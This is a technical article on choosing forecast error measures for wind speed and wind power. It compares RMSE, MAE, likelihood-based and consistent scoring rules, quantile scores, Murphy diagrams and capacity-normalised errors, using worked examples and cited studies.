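log L = −n log(2b) − (1/b) Σ |e|

If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, the model with the lowest MAE has the highest likelihood. Hodson suggests the RMSE as a first choice for normally distributed quantities, which tend to produce normal errors. For quantities such as daily rainfall, which are roughly exponential and tend to produce Laplace-like errors, he suggests the MAE. This doesn't settle which measure to use for wind speed, because wind speed is skewed, but usually less so than daily rainfall.

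Chai and Draxler had instead linked the MAE to uniform errors, where every size up to some limit is equally common. Hodson correctly disagrees, because the likelihood for uniform errors depends only on the largest error, so neither the MAE nor the RMSE is the right measure.

In the journal's published discussion of the draft, Hodson says that the evidence for one measure over the other is simply the ratio of the two likelihoods. The calculation is short. The best-fitting σ is the RMSE and the best-fitting b is the MAE, and putting them into the formulas gives

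log L (normal) = −n [log RMSE + ½ log(2π) + ½]

log L (Laplace) = −n [log MAE + log 2 + 1]

The Laplace distribution fits better than the normal whenever the RMSE is more than about 1.32 times the MAE. The ratio is about 1.25 in large samples of normal errors and about 1.41 in large samples of Laplace errors. All the nitrogen dioxide ratios in Chai and Draxler's example are above 1.32, so by Hodson's argument the MAE was the better measure there.

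For the six hours of wind speeds used earlier, the ratio is 1.41, but the Laplace likelihood is only 1.5 times the normal one, which is hardly any evidence. For the 100 hours with a single error of 20 m/s, the Laplace likelihood is more than a thousand trillion times the normal one. But the ratio shows only which of the two distributions fits better, and both may fit badly. In this case, 99 errors of exactly 1 m/s and one of 20 m/s look nothing like either distribution.

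### Fisher and Eddington

Both parts of this argument were in print by 1920. Stigler (2005), in *Fisher in 1921*, traces them to a 1914 book on the movements of stars by the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Eddington wrote that it was better to average the sizes of errors than their squares, though he admitted that most textbooks advised the opposite.

Ronald Fisher checked this claim for normal data in *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation* (1920). He compared two estimates of σ: the root-mean-square deviation from the mean, and the average size of the deviations multiplied by 1.25. In large samples, the second had 14% more variance. (Stigler gives this as 14% more standard deviation, but the figure fits the variance.) Estimating σ from the MAE therefore takes about 114 hours of data to match the precision of the RMSE with 100. Fisher also showed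 that squares give a more precise estimate than any other power, as Carl Friedrich Gauss had found in 1816.

Fisher then found, to his surprise, that for normal data, once the root-mean-square deviation is known, the average size of the deviations adds no information about σ. He later named this property sufficiency, and it became part of the theory of maximum likelihood that Hodson relies on.

Fisher knew that the result depended on the normal curve. The same article reports that the average absolute error is nearly as dominant when the data follow the Laplace curve. Fisher also let Eddington add a footnote. According to Hodson, it says that absolute errors often give better results in practice because real observations usually include some outliers.

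In 1960 the statistician John Tukey showed that a few outliers can make the average absolute deviation a more efficient measure of spread than the standard deviation. He mixed normal data with a small share of values from a second normal distribution, three times as wide. Less than 1% of such values was enough, according to Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014) in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, which surprised most statisticians at the time. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, gives a corrected threshold of 0.18%, or about 16 hours in a year of hourly forecasts. At 1%, by the same calculation, the average absolute deviation is 44% more efficient.

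Hampel also reports that even large, high-quality sets of measurements in astronomy and geodesy have slightly longer tails than the normal curve, and quotes another statistician as saying that "Normality is a myth". These are measurement errors, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts, but they show that the RMSE's theoretical advantage is small and easily lost. That advantage is in efficiency, which here means precision in estimating the spread of the errors, and it has no bearing on whether a user should care more about large errors.

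### When neither distribution fits

For errors that are neither normal nor Laplace, Hodson suggests first improving the model, then transforming the data. The flow of a river that never runs dry, for example, is roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is roughly normal. Errors in the logarithm will then tend to be normal too, so the MSE of the logarithms is a suitable measure. On this scale, a forecast of half the observed flow has the same error in a drought as in a flood.

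Squared log error works badly for values at or near zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and on a log scale the difference between 0.001 and 1 is as large as that between 1 and 1,000. For wind, a forecast of 1 m/s when the anemometer reads 0.1 m/s has a squared log error of 5.3, while a forecast of 12 m/s in a gale of 24 m/s has a squared log error of only 0.48. The measure would therefore penalize a harmless error in near-calm conditions eleven times as heavily as a forecast of half the true wind speed in a gale.

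Square roots are a milder transformation from the same family, known as Box-Cox, and they work at zero. With square roots, the missed gale counts more than four times as much as the error in the near-calm. The choice between two reasonable-looking transformations can therefore decide which errors dominate the score. Transforming the data also changes which value a forecaster should issue.

Another option is to assume a distribution with heavier tails, such as the Laplace or Student's t. The t-distribution's degrees of freedom control how heavy its tails are. With four degrees of freedom and a scale of 1 m/s, the penalty for an error e is 2.5 × log(1 + e²/4), apart from a constant. When an error doubles from 20 to 40 m/s, the squared penalty quadruples and the absolute penalty doubles, but the t penalty rises by only 30%. This makes the measure robust to faulty sensors, but it also means the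 penalty depends only weakly on how badly a forecast missed a storm.

Hodson considers a full likelihood the most versatile solution. In hydrology, for example, a modeller can combine the probability that a stream is dry with a lognormal distribution for its flow when it is not dry. A full likelihood is also needed to compare models whose errors follow different distributions. The table shows two imaginary wind forecasts, A with normal errors and B with Laplace errors.

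| Forecast | Error distribution | MAE (m/s) | RMSE (m/s) | Average log-likelihood per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Normal, σ = 2 | 1.60 | 2.00 | −2.112 |
| B | Laplace, b = 1.5 | 1.50 | 2.12 | −2.099 |

B is better on MAE and A on RMSE. B also has the higher likelihood. The difference per hour is tiny, but over 1,000 independent hours the likelihood ratio typically reaches about 700,000 to 1. However, B will be wrong by more than 8 m/s in about 42 hours a year, and A in about one hour every two years. Someone who has to shut down turbines or keep boats in harbour could sensibly choose A. The model with the higher likelihood accounts better for the observations, but it does not necessarily give the more useful forecast.

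Another drawback, which Hodson acknowledges, is that a likelihood means nothing by itself. An RMSE of 2 m/s gives a user some idea of the errors to expect, but a log-likelihood of −2.112 doesn't. One of the paper's two referees doubted that most readers would use the method and asked for illustrated examples.

### How well the assumptions fit wind

Hodson's derivations of the MSE and MAE assume that errors are independent and have the same spread. Hodson says that errors in models of river flow typically violate both assumptions, and the other referee objected that errors in a time series are likely to be strongly correlated. Wind forecasts have the same problems. A model that underestimates the wind by a fifth is wrong by 1 m/s in a 5 m/s wind and by 4 m/s in a 20 m/s gale. If a front arrives three hours later than forecast, the forecast is likely to be wrong for three hours in a row.

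Unequal spread can make normal errors look like Laplace errors. Suppose that the errors are normal, with a σ of 1 m/s in the 90% of hours with light or moderate wind and 3 m/s in the other 10%. Over all hours, the MAE is 0.96 m/s and the RMSE is 1.34 m/s. The ratio of RMSE to MAE is 1.40, so the simple test would favour the Laplace distribution, and hence the MAE, even though the errors in both groups of hours are normal.

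The correct likelihood in this case uses squared errors, each divided by the σ² for its hour. An error of 3 m/s in a strong wind then counts no more than one of 1 m/s in a light wind. This is statistically sound, because large errors are less surprising in strong winds, but it gives less weight to the hours many users care about most. It also requires a good estimate of how the spread of the errors changes with wind speed.

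Correlated errors make the evidence look stronger than it is. As an extreme case, suppose every error lasts exactly three hours. The hourly data then count each piece of evidence three times, and a likelihood ratio that should be 10 to 1 comes out as 1,000 to 1.

A full likelihood can allow for correlation between errors, but it may then rank forecasts in ways that surprise users. Suppose a modeller assumes that 80% of each error carries over into the next hour. The likelihood then penalises only the remainder, which is the error minus 0.8 times the previous one. The remainder is 0.4 m/s for a forecast that is always 2 m/s too high, and 1.8 m/s in size for one that alternates between 1 m/s too high and 1 m/s too low. If the assumed spread is the same for both, the first forecast has a much higher likelihood, although its errors are twice as large. That ranking may suit a modeller, who can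 subtract a steady bias, but not a user who has to act on the forecasts as issued.

The RMSE and MAE can still be useful for wind, but Hodson's argument does not justify calling either one optimal without first checking how the errors behave.

### Whether to report both measures

Hodson objects to the common practice of reporting both the RMSE and MAE and leaving readers to decide which is more relevant. If the evidence strongly favours one error distribution, the second measure is unnecessary and may confuse readers. If the evidence is close, Hodson suggests reporting both with weights, or putting them on the same scale and reporting a weighted average. For the six hours of wind speeds, the weights would be about 61% for the MAE and 39% for the RMSE.

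The referee who asked for examples replied that strong evidence for one measure is usually hard to obtain, and that using several is a practical way to avoid mistakes. Hodson answered that the likelihood ratio is easy to calculate, and that one could keep adding measures forever, such as the fourth power of the error.

Hodson is right that the calculation is easy, but that is also a good reason to report both measures. A reader who has the MAE, the RMSE and the number of hours can work out the likelihood ratio from the formulas above, which is impossible with only one of the two measures. By Fisher's result, the MAE adds no information about σ beyond the RMSE when the errors are normal, but the ratio of the two is a useful check on whether they are normal.

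Work from 2026 suggests that the habit persists. *Geometry-Aware Smoothing Selection for Noisy Scattered Surface Reconstruction* (2026), which includes tests on water-quality data, reports both the RMSE and the MAE because they respond differently to the dispersion of the errors. It adds the 95th percentile and the maximum of the absolute errors to describe the tails. *Networked Spatial Effects in European Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) also uses both, the RMSE to evaluate forecasts of the mean and the MAE because it is less sensitive to large errors. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing measures, recommends the RMSE when large errors are especially undesirable. That criterion depends on how errors affect the user, which a likelihood does not describe.

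## The case for matching the measure to the question and the cost

Hodson derives the measure from the distribution of the errors. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, starts instead with the forecaster's instructions. He argues that anyone who wants a point forecast must tell the forecaster in advance either which measure will be used to score it or which quantity to report, such as the mean or median of the likely values.

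Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, show why the instruction matters. In their example, a weather system has a 35% chance of bringing no rain to a place and a 2.5% chance of bringing more than 10 mm. The mean of the likely amounts is 2.9 mm, the median is 2.5 mm, and the 90th percentile, which the rain has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, is 7.0 mm. All three summarise the same knowledge, and without an instruction there is no standard way to choose between them.

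Gneiting uses a simulation to show how badly a comparison can go when the error measure doesn't match the quantity being forecast. Three imaginary forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and always reports the true mean for the next day. The "optimist" always forecasts 5 and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest MSE, but the pessimist, who looks at no data, has a slightly lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97. The prices are so skewed that each day's median is less than half the mean. If the statistician reports the median instead, the MAE falls to 0.86, well below the pessimist's. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) reports a similar result from a synthetic experiment, where scoring medians with the absolute error restored the expected ranking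 of the forecasters.

Wind speeds are less skewed than these prices. Baggio and Muzy (2023), in *Improving probabilistic wind speed forecasting using M-Rice distribution and spatial data integration*, fitted Weibull distributions, which are often used for wind, to records from eight stations in Corsica and the Netherlands. Their fitted values imply a mean of about 4.0 m/s and a median of 3.5 m/s at Figari in Corsica, and 3.4 and 3.2 m/s at De Bilt in the Netherlands. These figures cover all hours. A forecast for one particular hour has a narrower range of likely speeds, so the gap between its mean and median is usually smaller.

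Meteorologists mostly use squared error, whether or not they were asked to forecast the mean. In the 2008 volumes of four meteorological journals, Gneiting counted 109 papers that summarised forecasts by an average error. Of these, 98 used squared error and 19 used absolute error; some used both.

### Consistent measures

Murphy and Daan introduced the term "consistent" in 1985 for a measure that fits the forecaster's instruction. Write Y for the unknown observation, x for the forecast, S(x, Y) for the penalty and E for the average over the forecaster's probabilities. The measure S is consistent for a quantity T, such as the mean, if for every probability distribution and every alternative forecast x

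E S(T, Y) ≤ E S(x, Y)

An error measure is consistent for a quantity T if a forecaster who reports T can't expect a better score by reporting anything else. It is strictly consistent if every other forecast has a worse expected score. A measure can be consistent only for a particular quantity, not in general.

Squared error is consistent for the mean. Let m be the mean of Y. The rule that separated bias from variance in the MSE gives

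E (x − Y)² = (x − m)² + variance of Y

The forecaster cannot change the variance of Y, and the other term is zero only if x = m. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026) give essentially the same proof in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*. The result holds for the RMSE too.

Absolute error is consistent for the median. Suppose the forecaster raises x by a tiny amount d. The error grows by d if the observation turns out to be at or below x, and shrinks by d if it is above. The expected error therefore changes by

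d × [P(Y ≤ x) − P(Y > x)]

This is negative while more than half the probability lies above x, so raising the forecast helps until it reaches the median.

The quantile score treats the two directions of error differently. For a level p between 0 and 1, it is the average of

(1 − p) × (f − o) if the forecast is too high

p × (o − f) if the forecast is too low

With p = 0.5, the pinball loss is half the MAE. Raising the forecast from x by a small amount d adds (1 − p)d to the loss when the observation Y is at or below x, and subtracts pd when Y is above x. The expected change is d × [P(Y ≤ x) − p], so raising the forecast reduces the expected loss until P(Y ≤ x) reaches p. The best forecast is therefore the p-quantile, the value that the observation has a probability p of not exceeding.

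Some quantities have no consistent error measure. Gneiting proves this for the average of the worst outcomes beyond a given quantile, which is often used to assess financial risk. A forecaster who reported the average of the strongest tenth of likely winds would face the same problem.

### Two possible outcomes

Suppose a wind farm's output tomorrow at noon will be 0.1 of capacity with probability 0.6, or 0.9 with probability 0.4, depending on whether a front arrives in time. The mean is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42 and the median is 0.1. The table gives the expected scores of three forecasts, where RMSE is the square root of the expected squared error.

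| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | Quantile score, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (median) | 0.320 | 0.506 | 0.224 |
| 0.42 (mean) | 0.384 | 0.392 | 0.192 |
| 0.90 (0.7-quantile) | 0.480 | 0.620 | 0.144 |

Each of the three forecasts is best on one measure, although all three forecasters know the same facts. More data would not resolve this, because the MAE and RMSE rankings would still conflict over any number of such days.

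Over 100 such hours, a 100-megawatt (MW) farm would produce about 4,200 megawatt-hours (MWh). The mean forecasts of 0.42 add up to that total, although each will differ from the actual output by at least 0.32 of capacity. The median forecasts add up to only 1,000 MWh.

The most useful forecast depends on the decision. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, describe an investor who can pay a fixed price for an uncertain return and, ignoring taxes, should do so only if the mean return exceeds the price. If a trader can buy the farm's output at noon for the value of 0.3 of capacity, using the mean of 0.42 leads to the right decision, which is to buy, with an expected profit worth 0.12 of capacity. Using the median would lead the trader to refuse. For an even-money bet that output will exceed 0.3 of capacity, the median leads to the right decision, which is to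 decline, and the mean to the wrong one, because the chance of winning is only 40%.

Messner and colleagues point out that few wind-power costs grow with the square of the forecast error, but this is not a sufficient reason to drop squared error. The trader's loss from a bad decision does not grow that way either, yet the trader still needs the mean, and squared error is consistent for the mean.

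If errors in the two directions have different unit costs, the user needs a quantile. Suppose the operator of the 100 MW farm sells the forecast output a day ahead, and that each MWh costs €10 if the forecast was too high and €20 if it was too low. The correct level is

p = 20 / (20 + 10) = 0.67

Since this is above 0.6, the best forecast is 0.9 of capacity. Its expected cost is 0.6 × 80 × €10 = €480 for the hour, compared with €576 for the mean and €640 for the median. With equal unit costs, the best forecast would be 0.1, and it switches to 0.9 once a forecast that is too low costs more than 1.5 times as much per MWh as one that is too high. Real distributions are less extreme than this one, so the best forecast usually moves gradually as the cost ratio changes.

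Messner and colleagues suggest the quantile score for electricity markets that charge different prices for surpluses and shortfalls. They suggest the MAE where the cost is the size of the error times a fixed price, an arrangement they say is more common in contracts between forecast vendors and customers than in energy markets.

### Three models for one wind farm

Messner and colleagues fitted squared-error, absolute-error and lopsided models to one Australian wind farm, and their results show how large these effects can be with real data. The data come from the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition (GEFCom2014), which published two years of hourly output from ten farms and ECMWF wind forecasts for 25 to 48 hours ahead. The researchers converted forecast wind speed into power using local regression, which fits a separate straight line around each of a series of wind speeds and gives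 the most weight to hours with similar forecasts.

The lopsided error was the quantile score with p = 0.3. Under this score, a forecast that is too high counts 2.3 times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. The researchers fitted all three models to the first 10,000 hours and tested them on the remaining 6,789. The table gives MAE and quantile score as percentages of the farm's capacity, and MSE as a percentage of capacity squared.

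| Model fitted to minimise | MSE | MAE | Quantile score, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3.46 | 14.27 | 7.27 |
| Absolute error | 3.46 | 13.54 | 6.61 |
| Quantile score | 4.63 | 15.29 | 5.67 |

As the theory predicts, each model is best, or ties for best, on its own measure. If a user's costs follow the quantile score but they pick the provider with the lowest MAE, they would choose the absolute-error model and pay 17% more than necessary. With the squared-error model, they would pay 28% more than necessary.

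The table also reveals the bias of each model. Let H be the part of the MAE that comes from forecasts that were too high, and L the part from those that were too low. Then MAE = H + L, the quantile score is 0.7H + 0.3L, and the bias is H − L. Solving these gives

bias = 5 × quantile score − 2.5 × MAE

The result is about +0.7% of capacity for the squared-error model, −0.8% for the absolute-error model and −9.9% for the quantile model. The last figure would be a serious fault for a buyer who wanted the mean, but forecasts that are usually too low make sense for a buyer who loses 2.3 times as much when forecasts are too high as when they are too low.

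The tie on MSE is possible because consistency concerns expected scores. A model fitted to squared error does not have to win on squared error in every test, even with thousands of hours of data. In much shorter samples, the other rankings can change too. The experiment covers only one farm and one kind of model, so the 17% and 28% are examples rather than typical values.

### When the more accurate forecast is less useful

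Researchers distinguish a forecast's quality (how closely it matches the observations) from its value (how much users gain by acting on it). Messner and colleagues illustrate the difference with turbine maintenance, which requires an hour with no production. They compared the absolute-error model with a much cruder method that forecasts a suitable hour whenever the raw wind forecast is below 3 m/s. The third row of the table adds a method that never forecasts a suitable hour.

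| Method | Suitable hours found | Suitable hours missed | False alarms | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-error model | 1 | 593 | 3 | 6,193 |
| Raw wind forecast | 206 | 388 | 305 | 6,096 |
| Never forecast one | 0 | 594 | 0 | 6,195 |

The absolute-error model is right more often than the raw forecast, but it finds only one of the 594 suitable hours, while the raw forecast finds 206. The number of correct calls is a poor measure here because suitable hours are rare, and a method that never forecasts a suitable hour gets the highest count.

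The model probably performs so badly because it estimates the median. The median output is zero only if the chance of zero output is at least 50%. Output was zero in 206 (40%) of the 511 hours when the raw forecast was below 3 m/s, so a good estimate of the median would be slightly above zero in most of those hours.

Messner and colleagues conclude that the raw forecast would easily win in most practical applications, but that depends on the costs. The raw forecast misses 205 fewer hours than the model but gives 302 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a missed hour costs more than about 1.5 times as much as a wasted trip. This seems likely if calm hours are scarce and the crew is already on site, but less likely if each trip requires a boat.

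### How this view differs from the likelihood argument

If the likely values are symmetrical around their centre, the mean and the median are the same, so it doesn't matter which is reported. Hodson's argument then helps in choosing the measure that estimates this centre most precisely. The two views conflict when the distribution is skewed, because the most precise measure may estimate the wrong quantity.

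If river flows are roughly lognormal, for example, Hodson's approach leads to the MSE of the logarithms. Tyralis and Papacharalampous show that the best forecast under such a transformed measure comes from averaging the logarithms of the likely values and then undoing the logarithm. For a lognormal distribution, this gives the median. If the median flow is 100 cubic metres per second and the natural logarithm of the flow has a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean is 113 cubic metres per second. A reservoir operator who added up a year of such forecasts would expect about 12% too little water, even if every assumption about the errors was correct.

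The same problem arises when fitting a model. Tyralis and Papacharalampous cite a proof that, as the data grow, a fitted regression model converges to the desired quantity only if the error measure it minimises is consistent for that quantity. If a modeller who wants the mean chooses absolute error because the errors look Laplace-distributed, but the true distribution is skewed, the model will estimate the median instead, however much data it is fitted to.

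The likelihood and consistency approaches to choosing an error measure share more of their mathematics than of their advice. Gneiting notes that in 1911 the economist John Maynard Keynes asked which error distributions make the arithmetic mean the most probable value. His answer was the same family of formulas that now describes the measures consistent for the mean.

A forecaster can use both arguments in turn, first fitting a distribution by likelihood and then choosing which number to issue according to the user's question. Baggio and Muzy take the first step, using likelihood to train neural networks that predict the whole distribution of wind speeds. A user could then take the mean, the median or any quantile from such a distribution and score it with a measure consistent for that quantity. This seems the best way to reconcile the two views, though it requires more than a single number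 from the forecaster.

### When users do not know their costs

The obvious objection is that few users can say what an error costs them. A wind farm's costs depend on market prices that change by the hour, and a public forecast has thousands of users with different needs. *IEA Wind Recommended Practice for the Implementation of Renewable Forecasting Solutions* is guidance from an International Energy Agency expert group, written by Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues. They want evaluations to reflect a cost function but accept that a true one is often unavailable.

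Even if nobody specifies the question, the choice of measure determines which forecast has the best expected score. Taggart and Loveday examine SEEPS, a score that weather centres and developers of AI models use for rainfall. Its designers wanted every constant forecast to have the same expected score in the long run. Taggart and Loveday moved the rain system described earlier, unchanged, across nine imaginary places with different climates. To get the best expected SEEPS score, a forecaster would have to predict more than about 6 mm in the drier places and less than 0.2 mm in the wettest, which few people would knowingly ask for.

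Möhrlen and colleagues suggest a set of measures that approximates what the user does know about the cost of errors. For example, the user may know that errors matter more at certain times of day, near certain thresholds or at certain lead times, or that errors below some size don't matter. Messner and colleagues also recommend combining the bias, MAE, RMSE and quantile scores at several levels when the costs are unclear.

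Gneiting accepts using several measures, but only if all of them are consistent for the same quantity. By that standard, judging one forecast by both MAE and RMSE is unfair when the distribution is skewed, because the forecaster can't report the median and the mean in one number. The remedy is to let forecasters submit a separate number for each measure, which is practical in a competition or a trial but not when comparing forecasts that already exist. In that case, reporting both measures is still informative, as long as nobody treats a poor score on one as proof that the forecaster knew little.

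Even when forecasters agree to predict the mean, their ranking can depend on the measure, because many measures are consistent for the mean. A forecaster who knew the true mean could not expect to do better on any of these measures by reporting something else. Real forecasters do not know it, and they make errors in different places, which the measures weigh differently. Mean squared error (MSE) is one such measure. Another, known in finance as QLIKE, is o/f − log(o/f) − 1, where o is the observation and f is the forecast. Suppose the wind is 2 m/s in one hour and 20 m/s in the next. Forecast A is 1 and 20 m/s, and forecast B is 2 and 17 m/s. A has the lower MSE, 0.5 against 4.5, but B has the lower QLIKE, 0.007 against 0.153, because QLIKE depends on the ratio of observation to forecast.

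Ehm and colleagues offer a way to check all of these measures at once. They prove that every measure consistent for a given quantile, or for the mean, is a weighted combination of simple scores, one for each threshold at which a user might act. Each score penalizes a forecast only when the forecast and the observation fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The penalty is a fixed amount for the median and the distance between the observation and the threshold for the mean. A Murphy diagram plots each forecast's average penalty against the threshold.

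The six hours of wind speeds used earlier illustrate the version for the median. Forecast A is the original, which was 3 m/s too low at the peak. Forecast B is 1.2 m/s too high every hour. The table counts the hours in which each forecast was on the wrong side of a threshold.

| Threshold (m/s) | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |
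| 12.5 | 0 | 1 |

A crane operator who stops work at 11 m/s should prefer B if misses and false alarms are equally harmful. Someone who acts at 6.5 m/s should prefer A. Adding up the counts over all possible thresholds, not just these five, gives the sum of the absolute errors: 6 m/s for A and 7.2 m/s for B. A has the lower MAE because the MAE gives every threshold the same weight, including those at which nobody makes a decision.

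If one forecast's curve in a Murphy diagram is never above another's, the first forecast is at least as good under every measure consistent for the quantity being forecast. A user who needs that quantity can then choose the first forecast without knowing any costs. Ehm and colleagues draw Murphy diagrams for two methods of forecasting wind speed at the Stateline wind energy center in the United States, with 95% confidence bands around the difference between the curves. The *Murphy Diagrams* page for the scores software covers versions for the mean, quantiles and the Huber mean.

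Each diagram applies to a single quantity, so the user still has to know whether the mean, the median or another quantile is the right one. Choosing a quantile requires knowing roughly how the costs of misses and false alarms compare. If the curves cross, as they do for A and B, the user also has to know which thresholds matter.

Many users can name the thresholds that matter to them, such as a turbine's shutdown speed or a crane's legal limit, much more easily than they can estimate what every possible error would cost. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) uses such thresholds to build a score for weather warnings. It adds up penalties for misses and false alarms at a small number of decision points, and the warning service gives more weight to the points it considers most important. The score remains consistent with the instructions to the forecasters whatever weights the service chooses.

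## Normalised and percentage errors

An error of 2 m/s is two thirds of the average wind speed in a sheltered valley that averages 3 m/s, but only a fifth on an exposed ridge that averages 10 m/s. To compare forecasts for different places, people therefore usually divide the MAE or RMSE by some measure of the site's scale. The result is a normalised error, which has no units and is often written nMAE or nRMSE and given as a percentage.

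For a single site and period, a fixed divisor scales every forecast's score by the same factor, so it does not change the ranking or which forecast has the best expected score. The divisor matters when comparing scores across sites, seasons or published papers.

### Mean, spread and range

The wind speed forecasts for the six hours used earlier have an RMSE of 1.41 m/s. That is 12% of the highest observed speed, 18% of the observed range, 20% of the observed mean and 52% of the observed standard deviation, and researchers call all four figures nRMSE.

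*Forecasting solar power output in Ibadan* (2025) divides by the observed mean and grades an nRMSE below 10% as excellent, 10–20% as good, 20–30% as fair and anything higher as poor. A reader who applied that scale without checking the divisor could call the six-hour forecast good, fair or poor, depending on which divisor was used. Even with the right divisor, the scale favours windy sites, because the same RMSE gives a lower nRMSE where the mean is larger.

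The next table compares three imaginary sites.

| Site | Mean wind (m/s) | Standard deviation (m/s) | RMSE (m/s) | RMSE / mean | RMSE / standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered valley | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 50% | 75% |
| Exposed ridge | 10 | 4 | 2.4 | 24% | 60% |
| Trade-wind coast | 8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 15% | 80% |

The coast has the best forecast in metres per second and relative to the mean, but the worst relative to the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation moves the ridge from last to first. The coast's wind hardly varies, so a constant forecast of 8 m/s would have an RMSE of only 1.5 m/s.

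Dividing by the mean is a sensible way to show how large the errors are relative to the amount of wind. It fails for quantities that can average close to zero, such as the east–west component of the wind or a winter temperature in degrees Celsius. The mean also varies with the season. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) avoids dividing by mean output because solar errors would look inflated in winter, when output is low.

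The standard deviation is a better guide to how hard a site is to forecast. Its square, the variance, is also used in a skill score, the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the MSE to the variance. For a given MSE, a larger variance therefore raises the efficiency. *ECTO* (2026), which presents a neural network for wind power, reverses this effect when it attributes typically low efficiencies in its field to the large variance of wind power. If efficiencies really are lower for wind power than for river flow, the errors must be larger relative to the variance.

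The range is the least stable of these divisors because it depends on only two observations, the highest and the lowest, and can only grow as the record gets longer. If hourly wind speeds average 7 m/s and follow a Rayleigh distribution, a common simple model for wind, they exceed about 20 m/s for one hour a month on average, 24 m/s for one hour a year and 27 m/s for one hour in ten years. The lowest speed is always close to zero. An RMSE of 2 m/s is then about 10% of the range for a month's data, 8.4% for a year's and 7.5% for ten years', so the normalised error falls by a quarter with no improvement in the forecasts.

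A faulty sensor can have a larger effect. If the anemometer reads 60 m/s for one hour of the year, the RMSE rises slightly, to about 2.1 m/s, but the range rises to 60 m/s. The normalised error therefore falls from 8.4% to 3.5%, and the bad reading makes the forecast look more than twice as good.

Dividing by the highest observation has the same weakness, but *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) does it. *Enhancing Collective Self-Consumption through Water Storage Heater Flexibility* (2026) divides errors in electricity consumption, which has no installed capacity, by the year's highest demand, and errors in solar production by installed capacity. This is reasonable, but a 5% error for consumption is not directly comparable with a 5% error for solar.

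### Capacity, the wind industry's choice

For wind power, the standard divisor is the farm's installed capacity, its maximum rated output. Henrik Madsen and colleagues recommended it in 2005 in *Standardizing the Performance Evaluation of Short-Term Wind Power Prediction Models*, a protocol for comparing results across farms and forecasters.

There are good reasons to normalise by capacity. It is known in advance, is never zero and does not depend on the weather during the test. The errors are also easy to convert back into megawatts. *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (2026) notes that Belgian offshore farms average about 250 MW, so a 1% error is about 2.5 MW. A grid operator has to balance those megawatts whether the farm was expected to produce 20 MW or 200 MW.

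The drawback is that errors look small. Wind farms produce far less than their capacity on average, and the conversion is

error as a share of mean output = error as a share of capacity / (mean output / capacity)

At a farm that averages 30% of capacity, an MAE of 10% of capacity is 10/0.30 = 33% of mean output. The same MAE is 50% of mean output at a farm that averages 20% of capacity, and 22% at one that averages 45%. Readers can therefore learn little from a published "error of 10%" unless the author names the divisor.

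Dividing errors by capacity also makes forecasts look better for calm sites and calm months. A forecast of zero output every hour would have an MAE of 45% of capacity at the windiest of these farms and 20% at the calmest. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) divides its day-ahead wind errors by capacity, and the five-year averages in its *Monthly Incentives August 2025 Report* (2025) range from 3.87% in May to 5.36% in January. Stronger winter winds probably explain part of that difference, so it is fairer to compare each month with the same month in other years, as NESO does.

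NESO's error for August 2025 was 4.03% of capacity. The wind farms generated 4.4 terawatt-hours that month, an average of about 5.9 gigawatts (GW), and output peaked at 14.7 GW. Capacity must have been at least that high, so if the same percentage applied to the whole fleet, the average error was at least about 0.6 GW, or about 10% of average output. This estimate is rough because NESO excludes farms that it instructed to change their output and farms that withdrew after the forecast.

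NESO labels this measure "APE", which normally stands for absolute percentage error, an error divided by the observation. This ambiguity has caused trouble. In February 2026, someone asked NESO how often in 2025 its day-ahead wind forecast had differed from actual output by more than 10%. According to its *Request for Information* (2026), NESO asked whether the requester meant the mean absolute percentage error, and asked two questions about the volumes requested. It got no reply and refused the request as too general.

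Even "capacity" has several meanings. *An improved wind power prediction via a novel wind ramp identification algorithm* (2025), which draws on Chinese national standards, uses the capacity on line at each moment. If half of a 100 MW farm is down for maintenance, a 5 MW error is 5% of installed capacity but 10% of the capacity on line. Dividing by the capacity on line allows a fairer comparison with forecasts for fully working farms, but it gives more weight to hours when few turbines are running, which matter least to the grid.

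*Supporting renewable energy planning and operation with data-driven high-resolution ensemble weather forecast* (2025) also uses a capacity that can vary, and subtracts the normalised RMSE from 1 to get an "accuracy". Such figures sound more impressive than they are. If a farm's output averages 30% of capacity with a standard deviation of 28%, a forecast of zero for every hour has an accuracy of 59%. *State Transport Routing for Short-horizon Adaptation in Multi-horizon Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) makes a similar conversion for solar power, but more carefully. It divides by capacity for two datasets and by the spread of the training data for another, and warns that the score for that dataset, 86.517%, is not an accuracy relative to plant capacity.

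### What published wind power errors look like

In *Evaluation Metrics for Wind Power Forecasts* (2022), Piotrowski and colleagues tried to compare the errors reported in more than a hundred papers. The review gives the total as 106 in one place and 116 in others. They could use 66 papers in their tables of normalised errors. Another 41 either gave no normalised errors or left out the farm's rated power, which is needed to convert megawatts into a share of capacity.

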